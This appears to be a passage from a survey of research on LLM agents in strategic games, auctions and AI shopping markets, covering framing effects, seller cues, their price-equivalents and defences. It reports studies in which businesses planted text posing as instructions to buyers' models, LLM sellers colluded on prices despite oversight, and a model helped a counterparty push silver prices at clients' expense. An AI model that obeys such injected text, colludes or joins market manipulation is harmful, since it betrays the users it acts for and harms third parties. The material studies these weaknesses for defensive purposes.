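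In Snowdrift, also known as chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. GPT-4 defected every time in the business story, so two copies of it would have reached that outcome in every game. In the friends story, two copies would nearly always have cooperated, which isn't an equilibrium but gives both a much higher payoff than mutual defection.

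The most likely explanation is that the stories changed the models' goals. Friends who want a compromise care about each other's results, so a model playing such a friend has a reason to cooperate even when defecting would earn it more. If so, the story works as a vague instruction about goals, much like the personas discussed earlier. An owner who meant the story only as background would still lose money against a rival that defected.

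### Showing the payoffs

In one scenario from a more recent study by Cobben and colleagues, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. One version of the prompt explains in words which outcomes are better for each side, and another adds a numerical payoff for each outcome.

Across 14 models, the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios was 7.7 percentage points higher with the numbers than without them, and the share of choices that gave the two sides the highest total payoff was 10.6 points lower. The models' choices thus became more self-interested on average, but the models differed a good deal. The share of choices with the highest total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller models. It hardly changed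 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

Removing the story had a stronger effect. When models saw only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, they chose the equilibrium action 91 percent of the time on average. When they saw the stories without the numbers, both sides cooperated in 47 percent of cases.

Cobben and colleagues suggest that showing the payoffs prompts more self-interested reasoning. But the numbers also add information about the outcomes. A reader of the weapons story has to judge how bad an arms race would be and may count the people it would kill, whereas a table of payoffs implies that those judgments have already been made. Some of the change may therefore be a reasonable response to a clearer objective. Adding numbers unrelated to the payoffs would help separate the two explanations.

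A realistic story doesn't change everything about how a model handles a game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated two-action games, presented either abstractly or as financial decisions made by a chief executive. The researchers asked the models what they believed about the opponent's strategy and the game's equilibrium, and trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read the same information from the models' internal activity.

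The main findings were the same with and without the business story. The probes gave more accurate answers than the models themselves, and the models' beliefs became less consistent with the evidence as the game went on. The main exception in these games was that the smaller models were much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy with the business story.

This result concerns the models' understanding of the game. Sobotka and colleagues did not report whether the business story changed the models' actions, so the result doesn't contradict the large changes in cooperation. They also found that the models used their own beliefs poorly. In about 95 percent of the abstract games, the best action given the beliefs that the probes detected would have earned more than the model's actual play. A story could therefore change a model's choices without changing its understanding of the game.

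### What carries over to auctions and matching

These experiments most closely resemble a first-price auction that the same few bidders enter repeatedly. In such an auction, a phrase about payments or winning can shift bids substantially, which may help the bidders at the seller's expense. A company that wants to know whether its own prompt has this effect has to test the model against several kinds of rival, because success against a copy of itself shows little about how the model would do against a bidder with a different prompt.

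Bidding one's value is dominant in a single second-price auction, but not in a series against the same rival. Suppose two bidders both value every item at 30. If both always bid 30, neither makes a profit. If they take turns, with one bidding 30 and the other bidding zero, each wins every other item for nothing and averages a profit of 15 per auction. The bidder whose turn it is to lose can't gain by breaking the arrangement, because outbidding a rival who bids 30 means paying 30. A reminder about low payments could therefore have a strategic effect in a repeated second-price auction, but not in a single one.

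School matching usually happens once, and truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students under deferred acceptance, so there is no choice of equilibrium for a stray phrase to influence. Truthful ranking is not dominant under the Boston mechanism, where a remark that a school is popular can be a good reason to rank a safer school first.

The cover-story results are harder to transfer to auctions. They show that a story about friendship can change a model's choice even when the model has a dominant action. In a second-price auction, a bidder who wanted to help a friend might bid below value to let the friend win or pay less. But auction prompts normally state the item's value and the profit rule in numbers, which makes them more like the payoffs-only games, where most models played the equilibrium. The story should have even less effect if the prompt also tells the model to maximise its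 own profit. Researchers could measure any remaining effect by describing the rival bidders as friends in some auctions and as competing executives in others.

Some evidence comes from a richer mechanism, the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade whenever two offers are compatible. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as sellers and colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight could reduce the collusion, but urgency could sustain coordinated prices despite the oversight. Sellers that colluded more tended to earn less overall, because a seller holding out for a high price can lose the trade to another seller.

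## Seller messages and product descriptions

A seller can send text to a buyer's model through a product description or message, without access to the model's prompt. This text may contain real information about the item, but the seller gains when the buyer pays more, so the buyer has to decide how much of it to believe.

### How much to believe

Suppose a used camera is worth $40 to a buyer if it is in good condition and $10 if it is in poor condition, and half of all such cameras are in good condition. With no other information, the camera is worth $25 on average. If every seller calls their camera "high quality" regardless of its condition, the buyer learns nothing from the description, and the camera is still worth $25 on average.

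The message is informative only if some sellers of poor cameras don't send it. Suppose all sellers of good cameras say "high quality", and a share q of the sellers of poor cameras say it too. After hearing the message, the buyer should put the chance that the camera is good at 1/(1 + q).

| Sellers of poor cameras who say "high quality" | Chance that the camera is good | Average value to the buyer |
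|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | $25 |
| Half | 67% | $30 |
| One in five | 83% | $35 |
| None | 100% | $40 |

In a second-price auction, a risk-neutral bidder should bid the amount in the last column if the rivals know no more about the camera's condition than the bidder does. Refunds, fines and damage to a seller's reputation keep q low. If lying has no consequences for the seller, the buyer should assume that q is close to 1.

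Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages carry less information as the sender's interests move away from the receiver's. In the version that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses, quality lies between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an accurate estimate, and the sender wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b. Suppose all qualities are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. When b is 0.1, the sender can credibly reveal at most whether quality is above or below 0.3, and when b is 0.25 or more, the sender can't credibly reveal anything. The same is true of a seller who always wants the highest possible price, so a buyer should ignore that seller's praise.

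### False claims in a simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which models acting for customers searched for businesses, messaged them and paid for orders. Models also ran the businesses, which were restaurants or contractors. Each customer's model had to find a business that offered all the items and amenities the customer wanted at the lowest price.

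Some businesses added false text to their descriptions. In one version, they listed invented awards, such as a mention in the Michelin guide. In another, they claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers, and in a third, they warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. In two others, they added text that posed as instructions to the customer's model. The table shows the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible 3.0.

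| Customer's model | False awards, popularity or fear | Text posing as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Typically under 1.0 | Typically under 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Typically under 1.0 | 1.6 in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Payments rose | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Payments rose, especially with awards and popularity | Often all payments |
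| Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially with awards and popularity | Often all payments |

The stated objective makes this a fairly clean test of whether a model follows its instructions. Awards and popularity don't count towards that objective even if they are real, so a model that pays more often because of them fails the test. The food-poisoning warning is more relevant, since a customer who asked only for cheap tacos would still want to avoid contaminated ones. But the warning came from a competitor, which would benefit from it whether or not it was true.

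The order in which offers arrived had a larger effect than most of the false claims. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues call this anchoring, but a buyer who takes the first acceptable offer may just have stopped looking. That differs from a buyer whose counteroffer moves towards a high opening price. Stopping early does no harm if the offers are equally good. But in a separate experiment with businesses that differed, showing the models 100 search results instead of three lowered customers' total benefit by 4 percent for GPT-4o and by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

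### Nudges on product pages

Online sellers more often add a short line of praise than an outright lie. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a shopping website. In some trials, one product's page included an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points these lines added to the chance of choosing that product. The matched pairs had the same price and rating, while the ordinary pairs differed somewhat in both.

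| Buyer | Ordinary pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

When price and rating are equal, a buyer has to choose on some other basis and loses little by following a "best seller" label. Ordinary pairs are a harder test, and on those the label's effect on o3 fell to about a sixth of its size on matched pairs, while its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 fell only to two-thirds.

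On ordinary pairs, nine of the 17 models reacted less to these lines than people did, although Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models' biases were stronger than people's on every dimension they measured. A small effect can also come from another bias. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the lines because it nearly always chose whichever product it saw first.

The average also combines very different messages. The largest effect came from a line naming the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A sensible buyer would give some weight to a genuine Wirecutter recommendation, but in these trials the seller could have made it up. The second-largest effect came from "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount. Another message, "cannot be returned", describes a real drawback.

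When a sentence in the prompt said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, expert endorsements had almost no influence on the six models tested. When it said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them nearly every time. Users can therefore protect themselves against this kind of message, but the effect of the instruction is close to all-or-nothing. A model told that the user distrusts experts may also ignore a recommendation that the user would have wanted it to consider.

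### Position, badges and rewritten descriptions

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products shown in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges and estimated how much each affected the models' choices.

All three models preferred the top row but differed in the columns they favoured. By the paper's estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the second place of the top row about 27 percent of the time, and the same product at the bottom right 4.5 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which remained when they received the products as a plain text list.

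The shop's badges had very different effects on the models' choices. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the share to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 percent, and a notice that only a few items remained either had no clear effect or lowered it. The models responded roughly as they should under the discounting argument, since the shop awards the "Overall Pick" badge, while a "Sponsored" label shows that the seller paid for attention.

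Allouah and colleagues then asked a model to advise the seller. They gave it the page and the products' current market shares, and it rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer's model, but was not allowed to invent features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, for three buyers in each of eight product categories.

| Buyer's model | Average change in market share | Categories with a significant gain |
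|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | Toilet paper (+15.4), phone cover (+9.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepad (+21.8), office lamp (+16.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | Phone cover (+23.6), toothpaste (+9.0) |

The new description made no significant difference in the other 18 of the 24 combinations. With 24 tests, chance would produce about one significant result, but it is unlikely to explain gains of 20 points. A seller who can easily try several descriptions and keep the best one may care more about occasional large gains than about the average.

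The gains don't prove that the buyers chose badly, because a better description may mention a useful feature that the old one left out. To separate information from persuasion, researchers would need rewrites that state exactly the same facts as the original.

### Turning a cue into a price

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much extra a model will pay for a product because of a sentence added by the seller. They raise the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chooses it only half the time, and call the price difference at that point the sentence's *price-equivalent*. A change in market share doesn't measure this, because even a trivial sentence can determine nearly every choice when two products are otherwise identical.

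In each trial, the researchers showed a model two products with the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, and asked which one it would recommend to a customer. One product had an extra sentence, or cue, at the end of its description. The cued product cost 0 to 26 percent more than the other, in eight steps. The researchers used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and collected 24 replies for each pair at each price. They showed the cued product first in half the trials and gave the cue to each product in a pair equally often. The audit had 113,472 trials in total.

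Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the model chooses the cued product when it costs a fraction g more. The definition is

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The researchers draw a straight line between the two tested prices on either side of the point where the model chooses the cued product 50 percent of the time. If a model chose the cued product 60 percent of the time at a premium of 12 percent and 45 percent of the time at a premium of 18 percent, the price-equivalent would be 16 percent.

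A simple choice model helps to interpret the number. Suppose S(g) = F(δ − λg), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½, δ is the pull of the cue and λ is the model's sensitivity to price. The share reaches one half when δ = λg, so

price-equivalent = δ/λ

A large price-equivalent can therefore mean that the cue is strong, that the model pays little attention to price, or both.

The researchers ran the full set of cues on GPT-4o, an older model. The second column shows how often the model chose the cued headphones when the prices were equal.

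| Cue | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
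| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A printed serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

At equal prices, mentioning a serial number worked about as well as claiming 10,000 customers. But when prices were taken into account, the serial number was worth about $2.60 on $130 headphones, and the sales claim about $17. The sales claim was still worth 10.6 percent when the other product carried a neutral sentence of similar length.

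The effect of endorsements on GPT-4o also depended on their content. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for one from audio experts.

Some of these premiums are reasonable. If sellers can't easily lie about sales, a claim of 10,000 customers is evidence about the product, and a competitor's failure to make a similar claim may be evidence too. But the prompt gave the model no way to check the claims, and a buyer who thought any seller would make them should pay nothing extra.

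The last row of the table is the clearest case of an effect from wording alone. The competing product had the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which gives the same return rate as the positive version. GPT-4o would still pay about $29 more for the $130 headphones with the positive version. Other rewordings had no effect, such as changing "25%" to "1 in 4" or a rating of 4.8 out of 5 to 9.6 out of 10.

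The positive version of the return rate won only 72 percent of choices at equal prices but had the highest price-equivalent, probably because the two sentences about returns made GPT-4o less sensitive to price. With no cue, each percentage point added to the price lowered its log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1. The drop was about 0.3 with the claim of 10,000 customers and only 0.1 with the sentences about returns. Multiplying these slopes by the price-equivalents gives rough effects on the log-odds of 3.9 for the sales claim and 2.2 for the positive version of the return rate. The sales claim was therefore the stronger cue, but the sentences about returns reduced the model's price sensitivity more. Comparing a cue to a hidden discount leaves out this change in price sensitivity.

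### Price-equivalents in other models

The results for other models show why both parts of the formula matter. The last column below comes from a control without cues, in which one of two identical pairs of headphones cost 10 percent more. The model Jev returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text.

| Model | Over 10,000 customers | Audio experts | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | Chose the pricier identical product |
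|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product advertised as having 10,000 customers, even when it cost more than twice as much. But price had little effect on its choices anyway, since it chose the pricier of two identical products 44 percent of the time when there was no cue. Claude Sonnet was sensitive to price, and most cues had little effect on it. At equal prices, it chose the product described as running out in only 19 percent of trials.

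The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad differences. For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 10.2 to 17.7 percent, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Across the six pairs of headphones, it ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent. In another test on one pair, twelve truthful rewrites of a description, all containing the same cues, had price-equivalents of 2.3 to 8.0 percent. Jev's result for the sales claim rose from 2.0 to 10.8 percent when the model received the same products as structured data instead of a written prompt.

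The price-equivalent also depends on the alternatives. Allouah and colleagues calculated a similar number for the "Overall Pick" badge, namely how far a seller could raise the price without losing market share. The increases were 65 percent for GPT-4.1, 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far above anything GPT-4o showed in the audit. The badge came from the shop rather than the seller, but price also matters less when a model chooses among eight products that differ in many ways than between two that are nearly identical.

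### Requests from a trading partner

A counterparty that asks a model to do something can also choose how to describe the consequences. In the working manuscript *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, in a simulated silver market that used chat transcripts from a real lawsuit over price manipulation. Gemma traded for Deutsche Bank, and a trader at UBS asked it six times to help push the price of silver. A fall in the price could trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level.

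UBS made the same requests in five versions, each tested in ten simulated careers (episodes). The table shows the wording added to the first request, "Can you help me push silver down?", and how often Gemma traded in the direction UBS wanted.

| Version | Added wording | Went along | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 5% | 0–10% |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% | 15–33% |
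| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% | 2–18% |
| Blame | A similar loss, and "you're the one I need to change that" | 33% | 25–43% |
| Credit | A similar gain, and "your weight makes that happen" | 18% | 10–27% |

The increases under the loss and blame versions are statistically significant. Of the 35 trades under these two versions, 31 followed one of the first two requests.

The added wording gave Gemma little information that it should have relied on. In one blame episode, the market update that came with the first request showed that Gemma held no silver and had made no loss that day, so nothing on the screen supported the claim that it was "underwater". Going along in January did not significantly change the bank's earnings compared with refusing, but the total cost to clients whose stop-loss orders were triggered rose from $0.76 million under neutral wording to $2.81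 million under blame.

The score may include trades that Gemma made for its own reasons. Gemma made the requested trade in 20 cases under the blame version, but it never agreed to the request in its reply to UBS. However, coincidental trades should also occur under neutral wording, so they don't easily explain the difference between versions.

The wording of the earlier conversation seems to have mattered more than the wording of the latest request. Margolin returned to saved decisions and measured the probability that Gemma's next order would favor UBS. The probability was 18 percent with neutral wording throughout, 30 percent with the loss wording only in the latest request, and 44 percent with the loss wording only in the earlier conversation.

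A second small model, Ministral 3 14B, showed no framing effect in an exploratory test with five episodes per version. It complied with 27 percent of requests with neutral wording, 23 percent with loss wording and 33 percent with blame wording.

### When the receiver matters more

In a larger experiment, changing the appeal had almost no effect. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues ran 1,049 conversations between 15 models for *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026). In each conversation, one model, the holder, had $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Every model played both roles against every other.

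Who held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in how much changed hands, and who requested it explained 2 percent. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models that the researchers had trained to persuade were unusually generous as holders. Without these five, the holder explained 22 percent of the variation and the requester 4 percent.

In half the conversations, the requester was raising money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. This changed what requesters wrote: they named an individual in 80 percent of messages when raising money for one person and 44 percent when raising it for a group. But holders gave away similar shares of their money, 19.8 percent for one person and 22.0 percent for a group. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than about $6.50 in either direction.

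Holders that refused the first request usually lost the least. Training could change this behavior. After training on 8,000 persuasive dialogues with almost no refusals, Qwen3-8B gave away 84 percent of its money, up from 12 percent. Another small model's losses fell from 95 percent to 1 percent after training on conversations in which the holder kept everything.

### What could reconcile the two results

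The two findings are compatible if only some receivers are sensitive to wording. Margolin's main result comes from one model, and the second model showed no effect. Sadab and colleagues averaged over 15 holders, so a strong effect on one of them could disappear in the average. They found no sign that the change of appeal worked better for some requesters than for others, but checking whether it worked better on some holders than on others would be more useful here.

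Switching from one needy person to a group changes who benefits from a gift but gives no information about the holder. The loss and blame messages, by contrast, described Gemma as being in trouble and, in the blame version, as responsible for fixing it. A model may ignore the first kind of change and react to the second.

Instructions may also matter. The holders were clearly told to keep their money and gave nothing in 47 percent of conversations, which left little room for the quality of an appeal to affect the result. Gemma was told to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit, and had to infer that this ruled out helping UBS. It had also received years of simulated chat in the same wording before the first request to move the price, whereas the holders were asked for money in conversations of at most ten turns.

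Part of the contrast comes from how the two papers report their results. Going from 5 to 25 percent is a fivefold increase, but if half the requests had neutral wording and half had loss wording, the wording would explain only about 8 percent of the variation in Gemma's decisions. A dangerous effect can therefore look small beside the differences between models. The difference in reporting can't explain the whole contrast, though, because changing the appeal explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in the money experiment.

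A direct test would send the neutral, loss and blame requests to all 15 holders in the same game. Until someone runs it, the choice of model looks like the more important decision for an owner, but a model that doesn't respond to one kind of appeal may still respond to another.

### Seller messages in a formal auction

There is almost no evidence on how persuasive messages from sellers affect models' bids in formal auctions. Zhu and colleagues vary how the rules are described, but they tell each bidder exactly what the item is worth to it, so no seller describes the item.

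The closest study is *InfoBid* (2025), in which the seller decides how much bidders learn about their own values. With full information, the models bid exactly what they estimated the item to be worth. High-value bidders tended to bid too little when the seller put them in one group and told them only about their relative position. When the seller disclosed an average value, bids stayed close to it. *InfoBid* describes this as anchoring, but in a second-price auction, a risk-neutral bidder who knows only the average value of its group should bid that average, because it is the best available estimate of the item's value.

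These disclosures also differ from sales talk because they contain real information about the bidders' values. They can't show whether a model would raise its bid for an item that the seller calls a best-seller.

The results from shopping don't settle this either, because a shopper has to judge what a product is worth, and a cue may enter that judgement or break a tie, while a bidder with a stated value doesn't have to judge it. Researchers could add the sentences from the price audit to second-price auctions in two conditions. In one, the prompt would give the bidder's value. In the other, it would give a description from which to estimate the value, along with how often sellers of poor items make the same claim. Researchers could then calculate the correct bid as in the camera example and measure how far each model's discounting of the claim falls short.

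## When sensitivity makes a participant exploitable

Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 30 to a model, and a change of wording lowers the model's bid from 30 to 25. This costs the model's owner money only if the highest rival bid is between 25 and 30. Even then, the model has been exploited only if someone who gains from the mistake, such as the rival, chose the wording.

*Exploitability* is the most that another party can gain by choosing among the wordings it controls, compared with what it would earn under a neutral wording. Let G(w) be that party's average payoff when the participant reads wording w, and let w₀ be the neutral wording. Then

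exploitability = the largest value of G(w) − G(w₀) over the wordings the party controls

Only payoff-preserving changes count. A seller who earns more after truthfully announcing a longer warranty is offering a better product.

A model can be very sensitive to wording without being exploitable by the party that writes the wording. The "price to win" paragraph led Claude Sonnet 5 to bid a third less than its value, but an auctioneer who earns a commission on the price would lose money by using that paragraph.

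### The cost of a lone error

Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders whose values were spread evenly from 0 to 49. Suppose two of them bid their values, and let m be the higher of those two bids. The chance that m is below x is (x/49)², so the probability density of m is 2m/2401.

A bidder with value v who bids v − d loses by it only when m falls between v − d and v. In each of those auctions, the bidder misses a profit of v − m. Adding these up, weighted by their probability, gives

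expected loss = (2/2401) × (vd²/2 − d³/3)

A bidder who bids v + d wins at a loss whenever m is between v and v + d, and the same calculation gives the formula with a plus sign instead of the minus.

For a bidder whose value is $30, bidding $5 too low costs about 28 cents, and bidding $5 too high costs about 35 cents. Bidding the full value would earn $3.75 on average, so either mistake costs less than a tenth of the profit. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so bidding $1 too low costs about a cent.

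If the bidder with a value of 30 bids 35, the seller gains much more than the bidder loses. The seller's average revenue rises by about $2.22, of which about $1.90 comes from rivals who still win but pay more. If the bidder bids 25 instead, its two rivals together gain about $2.45 on average, at the seller's expense. An owner who checks only their own profits could therefore miss a large gain to the seller or the rivals.

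### When every bidder makes the same error

Now suppose all three owners use the same model, and a wording makes it bid $5 too much every time. The bidder with the highest value still wins, but the second-highest bid is $5 higher, so the winner pays $5 more. The highest of the three values averages $36.75 and the second-highest $24.50, so the winner's average surplus is $12.25 when everybody bids truthfully. The shared error transfers $5 of that to the seller.

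The table shows the average profit of the bidder with a value of 30.

| Who overbids by $5 | Profit of the bidder with a value of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $3.75 |
| Only this bidder | $3.40 |
| Only the two rivals | $2.17 |
| All three | $1.87 |

The shared error halves this bidder's profit. The bidder's owner can recover only 30 cents by switching to a model that bids correctly, because most of the loss comes from the rivals' high bids. Protecting the whole group requires a change that affects every bidder, such as a better model or clearer rules.

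If all the bids shift by the same amount, the seller's revenue shifts by that amount too, regardless of the number of bidders or how their values are spread. If a wording raises only one of the three bids by $5, the seller gains about $1.65 per auction on average, roughly a third of the gain when all three rise by $5.

Shared underbidding, by contrast, favours the bidders. The older models in Zhu and colleagues' tests bid $2.67 below value on average. If three bidders all did this, the winner would pay $2.67 less than if all three had bid their value. An auctioneer could recover some of that money by accurately reminding the models how the price is set. Each owner would still want their own model to follow the reminder, but the owners as a group would be better off without it.

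### Who writes the text

Whether these shifts create a risk depends on who controls each part of the prompt.

| Party | Text it may control | Error it gains from in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer or platform | Rules, order of items, badges | Overbidding |
| Seller | Description, messages | Overbidding |
| Rival bidder | Messages, where the format allows them | Underbidding |
| Owner | Objective, persona, spending limit | None |

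An owner who writes a bad persona harms only themselves and perhaps the other bidders. But if an auction site offers a ready-made bidding assistant, the site writes the text that the owner normally would. The risk-seeking persona made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above value on average. If three customers used an assistant that always overbid by that amount, the winner would pay the seller $8.40 more, out of the $12.25 they would otherwise keep.

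A rival can exploit a model's sensitivity to wording more easily in a negotiation, where it writes half the conversation, than in a sealed-bid auction, where it usually can't send text to the other bidders. This sensitivity can also harm people who take no part in the conversation. In the silver market that Margolin simulated, the blame wording hardly changed the bank's earnings but raised its clients' losses.

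### What an exploiter has to know

An auctioneer who knows which model the bidders use can usually buy access to it and test wordings in private. A general theory of bias isn't much help in choosing a wording. Loss aversion can predict higher or lower bids, depending on what the bidder counts as a loss, and describing a sealed-bid auction as a rising clock made Gemma's bidding better and Gemini's worse.

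How accurately an exploiter must predict a participant's response depends on the mechanism. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. A slight change in how the prosecutor argues the case shifts the judge's initial belief just enough for the same evidence to produce a conviction, and the prosecutor's payoff jumps to 0.66. According to the paper, a small error in predicting the judge's response can therefore greatly reduce that payoff.

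A seller with a fixed price is in a similar position. If the price is $31 and a buyer would pay $30, a wording must add at least $1 to the buyer's limit to produce a sale. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller's average gain has no such threshold because the other bids are unpredictable. Raising a bid can never lower the second-highest bid, so a seller profits on average from any wording that raises bids, even if it raises them by less than expected.

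### A platform and its sellers

Someone may be able to exploit a model without understanding it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online shop in which the platform and six sellers learned by trial and error which choices earned them the most. The platform chose how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments rather than on quality, which product got a badge, and whether to show a decoy product. The sellers chose how much to pay for a good position and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to AI buyers.

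The buyer was a formula based on published measurements of models' biases. It scored each product on quality and price, then added 1.30 for first place in the list, 1.20 for a badge and up to 1.50 for the most aggressive description. A higher score made a purchase more likely. The table shows the consumer's surplus (the chosen product's quality minus its price), averaged over 100 runs of 20,000 rounds.

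| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with ranking by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The platform profited when both sides learned, but the sellers' profits fell. Each seller had a reason to pay for position and adjust its description, and together they spent more than they gained.

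Aggressive descriptions helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality. Affonso attributes this to the larger margins on better products, which let their sellers invest more in descriptions. But the profit formula in the paper doesn't include this investment as a cost, so a simpler explanation seems more likely. Descriptions have more effect in prominent positions, and ranking by quality gives those positions to the best products. When the ranking depended only on payments, the sellers' learning cut consumer surplus by 69 percent.

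Position bias caused most of the harm to consumers. They lost 29.4 percent when the simulation included only that bias, but gained 10.3 percent when it included only the bias towards aggressive descriptions. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a platform can exploit a model through the order in which it lists products than that a seller can do so through wording.

The simulated buyer was also a poor judge of products. By the paper's formula, the best product scored only 0.05 more than the worst before the bonuses. A buyer with the same weights and no biases would choose almost at random and get a surplus of about 0.14. That is less than the biased buyer got even after the platform and sellers had learned to exploit it. The biased buyer relied on the platform's ranking and badge to find good products, so it did badly when the platform sold the ranking and badge to the highest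 bidder. A real model that could judge quality itself should lose less.

### A negotiator trained to win

Price negotiations provide stronger evidence that one model can take money from another. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, to buy products from a seller model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. The buyer's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It earned zero if the two models failed to agree and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

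The training used 802 products and the tests another 128. The table shows average rewards against several sellers. The default seller is an untrained copy of the same Qwen model, and the begging, insulting and unyielding sellers are versions of it with different personas.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
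| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer earned about twice as much from GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, even though it had not been trained against GPT-5.4. It also let more deals fail, closing 75 percent of these negotiations compared with GPT-5.4's 91 percent.

One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the model opened at $50 and paid the full $56. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, insisted that it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. The low opening offers appeared early in training. At first they led to deadlock, and many sellers walked away. Later the model opened low again but kept the seller talking, and about 90 percent of negotiations ended in a deal.

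Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to more persuasive language. That is plausible, but the trained buyer also chose its offers, and a patient buyer who starts at $10 may do well with plain sentences. To measure exploitability in the sense used here, researchers would have to repeat the trained buyer's offers, each with a neutral sentence, and compare the prices. The results still show that a party can learn to take a larger share from models it has not encountered before, including models that are stronger overall.

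### Comparing defences

An owner can try to protect a model by controlling what it reads, taking part of the decision away from it, or choosing a different model. None of the defences in the table stops every kind of exploitation.

| Defence | Tested as a defence? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tested rule text | Yes, in auctions and matching | Seller messages, misreadings by new models |
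| Ascending clock | Yes, in auctions | A confusing description of the item's value |
| Computing the choice in code | Yes, in price comparison | Misreadings before the calculation |
| Averaging over paraphrases | Not in auctions | Errors that all the paraphrases share |
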